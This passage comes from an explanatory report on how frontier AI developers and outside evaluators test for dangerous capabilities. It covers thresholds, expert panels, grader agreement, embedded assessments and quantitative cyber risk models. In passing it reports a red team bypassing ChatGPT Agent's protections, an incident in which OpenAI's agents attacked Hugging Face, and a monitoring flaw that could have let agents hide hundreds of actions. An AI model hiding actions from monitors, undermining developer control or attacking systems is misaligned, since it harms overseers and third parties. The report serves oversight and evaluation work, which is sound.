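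Attackers with more money can make more attempts. If a model succeeds 3% of the time, an attacker has a 14% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. Zhang cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which larger computing budgets were associated with higher success rates on cyber tasks. Evaluators who choose the number of attempts to suit their own budget may therefore report that a model can't do something a well-funded group could get it to do.

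It is harder to decide how much money a test should assume an attacker has. Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money on its programme. A test that assumes a typical budget would be realistic for most plots but could miss the kind that kills the most people.

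Extra time lets an attacker recover from failures and learn from them. Study participants start by learning unfamiliar tools, a stage that a real attacker with six months would get past. If the study is short, evaluators can mistake the participants' inexperience for a weakness in the model.

The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, too many to test. Planners can narrow the list by asking which attackers would fail without the model but might succeed with it. Zhang based the levels for money and time on records of past attacks, and the levels for the other four attributes mainly on existing theories and classifications. The records contain little data on the most expensive operations, and AI could change what an attack costs. Zhang also doesn't test whether profiles make evaluations more accurate, but writing down a profile takes little effort and lets readers see when two results aren't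 comparable.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do, and a risk threshold by how much expected harm people will accept. Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. Suppose a system lets insiders succeed in 10% of attempts. If five insiders try each year, one succeeds about every two years. If fifty try, about five succeed each year, so the risk is ten times higher even though the capability is the same. The risk could fall again if companies improved their defences.

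A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but no test measures it directly. Evaluators can test a capability threshold, but it can become outdated as attackers multiply or defences improve. Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds, and let planners derive them from an unacceptable level of risk or from a comparison with what attackers can already do. Irregular advises settling the link between capability and risk before designing the evaluation. In the insider example, that would mean writing down whether to expect five attempts a year or fifty. Jackson and colleagues would go further and use quantitative risk models to make the link.

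According to Gekker and colleagues, a usable capability threshold needs three properties. It should be reasonably convenient to measure. It should correspond closely to the harm scenario, so that someone can explain why a system at that level makes the harm more likely. It should be easy to resolve, meaning that experts looking at the results can agree on whether the system has crossed it.

Many thresholds lack one of these properties. A score of 80% on a set of public hacking puzzles is easy to measure and hard to dispute. But some hacking competitions include general computer science puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, and a model could gain points on these without getting better at attacking a network. The threshold "could seriously disrupt a power grid" is much closer to the scenario, but experts could argue at length about whether a model meets it.

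OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence has a similar problem. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they cross each new level of general capability. According to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, it sees perplexity as the closest available measure of a model's "IQ" and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is precise but not tied to a harm scenario, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they would help someone attack a network. A general threshold might still help decide when to begin detailed testing, especially for harms that nobody has thought of yet.

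### Where the published wording leaves room for dispute

OpenAI has two thresholds in each domain, High and Critical. It summarises High as the level at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the level at which a model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level.

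| Domain | High | Critical | Words that people could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | "Meaningful", "enables", "highly dangerous" |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes new attack strategies from a broad goal | "Reasonably hardened", "many", "novel" |
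| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Equivalent", "superhuman", "generational" |

Even when a trial has a clear outcome, experts could disagree about whether the model gave "meaningful" help. If 2 of 50 novices completed a task without the model and 5 of 50 completed it with the model, one expert could say that the success rate more than doubled. Another could reply that 90% of the people with the model still failed and that the difference might easily be chance. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

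Developers also disagree about who counts as a novice. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). According to Zhang, who collected the wording of twelve companies' policies, Anthropic describes the actor for known weapons as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* technical background, so a physics graduate would fit Anthropic's description but perhaps not OpenAI's. Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of a medium-skilled actor. The same volunteer could therefore count as a novice at one company and as moderately skilled at another, and the trials would produce different figures for uplift.

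The wording for novel weapons is even looser. Anthropic refers in one place to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and elsewhere to well-resourced and well-staffed actors. On Zhang's scale, a moderate budget starts at $50,000 and a substantial one at $10 million, so the choice between the two phrases could change the cost of the test by a factor of 200. OpenAI's Critical level refers only to "an expert". A model that helps an organised team but does little for an expert working alone might meet Anthropic's description but not that part of OpenAI's.

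A threshold can also shift when somebody paraphrases it. OpenAI's framework requires a Critical cyber model to work "without human intervention", but its announcement that Astra had met the threshold describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed a person to step in twice during a long attack would fit the second description but not the first. The announcement also refers to "well-protected systems", while the framework specifies hardened critical systems and flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI may have been trying to write plainly for the public, and here the looser wording would make a developer more cautious because it makes the threshold easier to meet. But a company that wanted to clear a model could paraphrase the threshold in a way that made it harder to meet.

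OpenAI calls the fivefold acceleration in its threshold for AI self-improvement a lagging indicator. A developer that observed that speed for three months before declaring the threshold crossed would already have made about fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace. The alternative criterion, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't specify how to recognise one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework gives no details of the evaluations behind its thresholds. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which result would count as crossing a threshold.

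Developers have some good reasons to keep the wording broad. Nobody in 2023 could have written a precise test that would still suit the models of 2026, and a published pass mark gives companies a reason to train models to score just below it. Developers could keep the broad wording in the policy and, before testing each model, set a concrete version that specifies the group of participants, the number of attempts and the score.

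### Do measurable domains crowd out the rest?

If a domain has to be measurable before a developer tracks it, the developer may neglect dangers that are hard to test. Critics often cite persuasion as an example. The first version of OpenAI's framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It now relies on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. OpenAI said persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing and argues that the need for a wider response from society does not "get OpenAI off the hook".

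Persuasion is easier to measure than help with biological weapons. Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation with a model, and compare the change with what a skilled human achieves. It is harder to show how a change of opinion would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and opinions can also change back. Persuasion therefore seems to meet the criteria of severity and of sudden or irreversible harm less clearly than the criterion of measurability. Nuclear weapons are a better example of a domain that is hard to track because it is hard to test.

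OpenAI's position has some merit. Without a harm scenario, evaluators could show that a model is more persuasive than the last one, but nobody would know how to respond. Rules on political use and investigations of real influence campaigns may also catch more misuse than a test before release. The argument is weaker on irreversibility, because a harm that builds up slowly can still be impossible to undo. A country can't easily rerun an election, and people who have lost trust in its institutions may not regain it when the false claims stop.

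Persuasion is also a step in other harm scenarios. A hacker may need to talk an employee into giving up a password, and OpenAI's research category of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Cyber evaluators can test this kind of persuasion with consenting volunteers and dummy passwords, and can say exactly which harm a success would make more likely.

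OpenAI could sensibly put mass persuasion on its research list. For capabilities on that list, it commits to developing threat models, improving its measurements and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. This costs much less than full tracking and makes someone responsible for noticing if the evidence becomes more worrying. Leaving persuasion off both lists saves OpenAI little money and makes it less likely that anyone will work out what level would be dangerous.

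## Who should take part, and how independent should they be?

Once planners have a harm scenario and a threshold, they need people who can turn these into a test and judge the results. "Expert review" covers at least four jobs, though planners often treat it as one. A person who does one of these jobs well may do another badly.

### The jobs that experts do

| Job | What it demands | What can go wrong without it |
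|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios and tasks | Recent hands-on skill, and knowledge of how real attackers work and fail | The tasks cover textbook knowledge that never stopped anyone |
| Probing the model | Skill in the domain, plus experience in getting the best from models | A weak prompt or a missing tool makes the model look harmless |
| Grading answers | Enough practice to see whether a plan would work, and patience with a scoring guide | Graders reward fluent answers that would fail |
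| Advising on thresholds | Knowledge of attackers and defences, and some statistics | The panel picks a level that the test is too small to detect |

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to design the tasks for an early study of biological risk, described in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). It also recommended that domain experts help with grading, to assure readers that the evaluation is objective. OpenAI used outside experts partly because no single organisation can easily hire leading specialists in every relevant field.

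Hands-on skill fades, so a professor who has run a virology group for twenty years but spent the last ten writing grant applications may have forgotten which steps beginners fail at. The technician who trains new students would know. Police officers, intelligence analysts and people who respond to break-ins know more about real attackers, but some can speak freely only to people with a security clearance. Planners can ask a small cleared group to check the scenario and tell everyone else only whether it is realistic.

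Domain experts can also be poor at using AI. OpenAI warns that a claim about a model's capability is only as strong as the methods used to elicit that capability, and that using a standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) can lead evaluators to underestimate what the model can do. A biologist testing a model should therefore work with someone who knows how to get good results from it.

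Mixed teams can also find dangers that specialists working alone would miss. The American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, assembled a team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security to examine OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined conventional hacking with a technique specific to AI agents, and got past the product's protections in about half of its attempts. A team with only conventional hackers might have stopped after concluding that the flaws were unusable.

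A statistician should take part from the planning stage, though teams may leave one out because the job sounds like it belongs at the end. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and the plan allows 20 attempts. A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 20 about 12% of the time, and a statistician can point this out before the experts spend a month writing tasks.

Planners should also have someone other than a task's writer grade the responses, because writers tend to see the answer they had in mind. Advisers on the threshold should settle it before they see the model's scores.

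### Choosing a panel and recording dissent

A good way to choose a panel is to list the steps in the harm scenario and find people who have done each one, or a harmless equivalent, in the past few years. The bottleneck step needs at least two specialists so that they can check each other's opinions. If the developer recruits from its own contacts, it will mostly find people who are already on good terms with it. Professional societies or a government institute could nominate some of the members instead.

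The panel should be able to add scenarios as well as judge the ones it receives. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, discusses a public competition with a $500,000 prize fund for finding vulnerabilities in two OpenAI models. She welcomes the invitation but asks who decides what counts as evidence and which risks are worth addressing. Contestants had to find problems that nobody had reported before, but it was unclear which problems OpenAI already knew about or had fixed. An expert panel with a narrow brief could likewise never examine the most worrying problem.

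Planners should deliberately include disagreement. People who choose a career in biosecurity probably worry more about engineered pandemics than other biologists do, and people who build AI products may worry less. A panel could include one qualified person who has argued publicly that the risk is exaggerated and another who has argued that it is underrated. Each member should write down a judgement before the group meets, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone else's opinion. (Combining experts' probability estimates needs a more formal procedure.)

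A vote count can hide who disagreed and why. Suppose four of five experts conclude that a model can't guide a novice through a difficult laboratory step, but the fifth, the only one who has taught that step, thinks it can. "The panel concluded by four to one" would be accurate but misleading, because it leaves out the dissenter's experience. In the earlier example, the developer should restrict the system once the probability of danger passes about 1%, so it should do so even if it thinks the dissenter has only a 5% chance of being right.

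Giving weight to every dissent could let any alarmist veto the panel's conclusion. To prevent that, the panel can require dissenters to name the step they dispute, their evidence, and a result that would change their mind. The evaluators can then often test the claim. If a dissenter can't name such a result, the other members have good grounds to give the objection little weight, but they should still publish it.

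### Conflicts of interest

Medical bodies have had to deal with experts paid by the companies whose products they judge. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes two rules on conflicts of interest. The journal *PNAS* treats an interest as relevant if it arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. American heart associations count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion. They let panellists with such ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

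The second rule suits AI well. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for a developer or hope to, so banning everyone with a tie would leave few competent members. People with ties can explain what they know and leave the vote to others. The declaration should cover jobs, consulting, grants, shares, close relatives' interests and job offers under discussion, whether they involve the developer or its rivals. Someone who is suing the developer or has built a career on criticising it should declare that too.

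The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard for independence called AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman argues has large gaps. The standard's employment question covers only evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. A person could leave OpenAI, join an evaluator and assess OpenAI's models without having to answer yes. In METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock-market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required, but a standard shouldn't rely on evaluators to volunteer such information.

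The standard also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but, according to Bak-Coleman, does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Readers could reasonably want to know about the stake even if it gives Anthropic no control, because a damaging finding about OpenAI might help Anthropic.

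### Blind double grading

A grader who knows that an answer came from an AI system may score it more harshly, or be too easily impressed. In blind double grading, two experts score every answer without knowing who or what produced it or how the other scored it. A coordinator removes names and formatting, shuffles the answers and adds a few whose quality is already known. A third expert settles disagreements. The planners should report how often the first two experts agreed, because the single final grade for each answer doesn't show whether they did.

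Blinding can fail if AI prose has a recognisable style. Planners can check by asking graders to guess the source of each answer. If half the answers came from AI and the graders guess correctly 90% of the time, the grading wasn't blind.

Two graders can agree often just because both call nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

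κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged the same number of answers but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The following cases each involve 100 answers:

| | Each grader flags 50 | Each grader flags 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
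| Both call the answer dangerous | 40 | 3 |
| Only the first does | 10 | 7 |
| Only the second does | 10 | 7 |
| Both call it safe | 40 | 83 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

When each grader flags half the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.6. When each flags ten of the 100 answers, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). They actually agree on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. The second pair agree more often, but mostly about answers that are obviously safe. A grader who called all 100 answers safe without reading them would agree with either member of that pair 90% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

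This could change the outcome of an evaluation. Suppose the threshold is that 10% of the answers are dangerous. In the second case, counting only the answers that both graders flag gives 3%, which is below the threshold, while counting those that at least one grader flags gives 17%, which is above it. Planners need to choose the rule before grading starts, and with agreement this poor they should probably rewrite the scoring guide and have new graders start again.

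Kappa depends on how many answers are dangerous, even when the graders' skill stays the same. Suppose each grader correctly flags 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of answers however many are dangerous, but their kappa will be 0.64 if half are dangerous and only 0.39 if a tenth are. When flags are rare, a few answers can also change kappa a lot. If the second pair had agreed on five dangerous answers instead of three, their kappa would have doubled to 0.44. Planners should therefore publish all four counts as well as the kappa, and could add more dangerous answers to the batch on which graders practise.

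High agreement among graders doesn't show that they are right. Two people who trained in the same laboratory may share a mistaken belief about which step is difficult. Having graders score answers of known quality can expose some of these errors, and so can choosing graders with different backgrounds.

### What outside evaluators need

Developers invite outsiders partly because their own staff have blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this reason, along with checking safety claims and increasing transparency. Outsiders can find more when they have more access and time. Who pays them and what they can publish affect how much everyone else learns from their work.

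Capability evaluators should have access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse, its unedited reasoning, and tools as good as an attacker could build. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public had only OpenAI's assurance, based on testing that the company had commissioned.

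Time can be just as limiting. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site for two days, and later visits brought the total to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest of its own, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

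An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Having the developer pay a fee in advance, whatever the result, reduces the problem. A fund that all developers pay into, with someone else choosing the evaluator, would reduce it further. An evaluator that refuses payment from developers still has to pay its staff, and Bak-Coleman argues that the Evaluator Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. He also points out that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators, since even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited back.

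Evaluators have often had weak publication rights. METR carried out its June evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve METR's post about it. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which at least let readers take it into account.

### The pledges of September and the agreements of November

After the Hugging Face attack, both leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised evaluators more independence. Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to internal systems that outside testers normally lack. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".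 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also published seven principles for assessors, including time to fix findings before publication.

In negotiations on 5 October, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text. Anthropic had already named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the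 details of access and reporting were still to be settled.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of all four.

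| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, perhaps, its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of the monitoring work is not yet agreed |
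| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce gives the fullest account. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a workspace. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw reasoning and records of earlier tests. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full, unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its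 access is not comparable to an employee's. The two organizations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

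### Whether access amounts to evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common objection. A company can gain credibility by letting independent experts in and announcing that they are examining its models, before they have found anything. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that under the November agreements only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

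Thezvi is glad the work is happening and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but he points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes criticism from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They know OpenAI from the inside, but people it has just fired aren't neutral. Even excellent reports would reveal little about dangerous capabilities, since the work mostly concerns alignment and monitoring.

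Outsiders can't check much without internal access. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Nobody could have found that by using the public product. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

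This pilot is good evidence that access helps a developer find its mistakes, but weaker evidence that the public can rely on the published results. A published flaw is believable even if the developer controlled the process, because the developer had no reason to invent it. A clean report is much harder to interpret, because the developer may have removed findings. Suppose a dangerous problem has a 10% chance of existing, and evaluators would find it 80% of the time if it did, with no false alarms. If they can publish everything, a clean report lowers the probability to about 2%. If the developer secretly removes half of their findings from the report, a clean report lowers it only to about 6%.

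The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers treat a heavily redacted report as unclear instead of clean. METR and Redwood lacked this right in the summer, but Apollo and Transluce each obtained a version of it in November. That improvement matters more for public evidence than a few extra weeks on site would.

### What confidentiality can justify

Developers have reasons to be cautious about outside evaluators. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival, perhaps without meaning to. Publishing a flaw before it is repaired could help attackers, so a short delay is sensible if it has a fixed end. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before letting outsiders read its code. But OpenAI could also use this screening to keep out a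 tough critic, so it should have to give a reason whenever it rejects someone.

Some of the precautions would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. An observer might discourage staff from speaking candidly. Barring simultaneous work would protect secrets, but it would also make developers harder to compare and shrink the already small pool of people who can do the evaluations.

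Secure hardware can sometimes let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes evaluations in which the model and the test questions go into a sealed part of a processor, which runs open-source code that both sides have agreed on in advance. The evaluator doesn't see the model's inner workings, and because the questions are hidden too, the developer can't train the model on them. One evaluation, run with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used a private set of prompts. The method looks well suited to a fixed list of questions, but is less useful to an evaluator who wants to follow up a strange answer or ask an engineer why a safeguard was switched off.

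Those investigations will still produce disputes over redactions. Reuters cites a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that what developers regard as intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, but somebody has to decide which redactions fall under that rule. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, who all belong to the organisation being assessed. A government institute with security-cleared staff could read the full report and rule on each disputed passage without revealing the developer's secrets to a competitor.

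## How can expert estimates connect a test score to real harm?

A test score describes an AI system, but the decision rule depends on the amount of harm the system would cause. Suppose a model solves hacking puzzles that take the best human teams five hours. Before releasing it, a developer would want to know how many attacks that now fail would succeed, and how much damage they would do. Nobody can measure that in advance, so risk analysts divide the question into smaller ones, use data where they have any, and ask experts to estimate the rest.

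### The arithmetic of a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build a risk model from much the same factors as Anterola and colleagues, but count the attackers separately from the attempts each one makes in a year:

expected harm = attackers × attempts × P(success) × damage

P(success) is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Since every step has to work, it is itself the product of the probabilities for each step. Each of these assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier steps.

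In a hypothetical example, 50 criminal groups each attack four large companies a year, or 200 attempts in total. They get in by phishing 40% of the time. Once in, they produce working malware 25% of the time, and when they do, they steal or extort money half the time. The chance of success is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50, or 5%, so ten attempts succeed. At $2 million each, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model raises the success rate for producing malware from 25% to 35% and nothing else changes, 14 attempts succeed and the expected harm is $28 million, or 1.4 times as much.

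Evaluators can also use the formula to find the bottleneck. If attackers already succeed at a step 95% of the time, even a perfect model can add only about 5% to the harm at that step. If they succeed 5% of the time, the model could multiply the harm by up to 20.

### The IDEA procedure

Many of these numbers have to come from experts. The best-known way to collect them is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts make separate estimates, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise over several rounds until they converge. A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) doesn't require them to agree.

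*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot of this approach by the research organisation SaferAI. SaferAI took five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks listed with the fastest human team's time for each. The experts imagined a criminal group attacking a large American company with a model's help. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of creating working malware if that puzzle was the hardest one the model could solve. SaferAI told them that the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

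1. **Investigate.** Each expert read about the puzzle alone and wrote down an estimate and a short reason, in seven and a half minutes.
2. **Discuss.** The experts saw their group's answers and talked for five minutes with a moderator. This step is meant to expose misreadings and share evidence. One expert gave 75% for the easiest puzzle before the discussion and 30% after it.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert had two and a half minutes to give a final figure.
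4. **Aggregate.** The analysts averaged the final figures and fitted a curve through the five averages.

In a fuller version of the procedure, experts give four numbers instead of one: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Letting experts choose the range and then say how sure they are of it is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

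### What the pilot found

SaferAI invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question, but SaferAI excluded two of the seven because they had misread what they were asked. The other five experts' answers suggested that the models of the time raised the chance of successful malware from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%. With everything else in the risk model fixed, expected harm would be 1.2–1.4 times the original level in the first case and 1.6–2.6 times in the second.

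These ranges don't show a split among the experts, who worked in two groups. The averages below cover the five people who gave a full set of valid answers.

| Fastest human team's time | Group A (three people) | Group B (two people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

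For the hardest puzzle, everyone in Group A gave 70–75% and everyone in Group B gave 38%. The overall average, 58%, is at least 12 percentage points away from every individual estimate. Using Group A's figure would multiply expected harm by 2.9, and using Group B's would multiply it by 1.5.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development involves many connected ones. They also thought few people know how to use a model well. Each group settled on its argument while talking, so the five answers may be closer to two independent opinions than five.

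The disagreement is useful because evaluators can test whether skill at puzzles carries over to an actual attack. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles won't settle this. They recommend tests closer to the real step, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people.

The pilot had other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. They also weren't sure whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or just once, or how well the company defended itself. The multipliers also depend heavily on the 25% starting point that SaferAI supplied. A rise of ten percentage points from 25% multiplies the harm by 1.4, but the same rise from 10% would double it.

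### When more than one factor changes

The assumption that everything else stays fixed is doubtful. A model that helps write malware probably also helps write phishing emails and move around a network. If it multiplies the chance of success at each of the three steps in the earlier example by 1.4, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 5% to almost 14%, and the harm is 2.7 times as large. If easier attacks also attract 50% more groups, the harm is 4.1 times as large.

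Other changes could reduce the harm. SaferAI asked its experts to assume that attackers could use the model's full capabilities. If safeguards instead keep half the groups from using the model, the average chance of success at the malware step is 30% rather than 35%, and the harm is only 1.2 times the original. Defenders can also use AI, and if they cut the attackers' chance of success at the final step from 50% to 35%, that would be enough to cancel the gain in malware. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models omit this effect because they treat defenses as fixed.

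Multiplying average estimates can also give the wrong answer when the same uncertainty affects several steps. Suppose a model will either help attackers a lot, giving them a 60% chance of success at each of three steps, or help very little, giving them 20%, and both cases are equally likely. The average chance at each step is 40%, and multiplying the three averages gives 6.4%. But the chance of getting through all three steps is 21.6% in the first case and 0.8% in the second, which averages 11.2%. An analyst who treated the steps as independent would miss more than 40% of the expected harm. Jackson and colleagues report that most risk models assume independence, partly because estimating correlations is laborious, with 45 possible pairs for ten factors.

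### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025 SaferAI and its collaborators published a much larger exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They model nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, estimating all four factors and expressing harm in dollars a year. To combine the estimates, they run thousands of simulated draws, taking all the numbers in each draw from a single expert. If an expert is pessimistic about several steps, the draw reflects that pessimism at each of them, which deals with part of the correlation problem.

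The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that could require 50 sets of estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, language models playing the part of experts estimated AI's effect.

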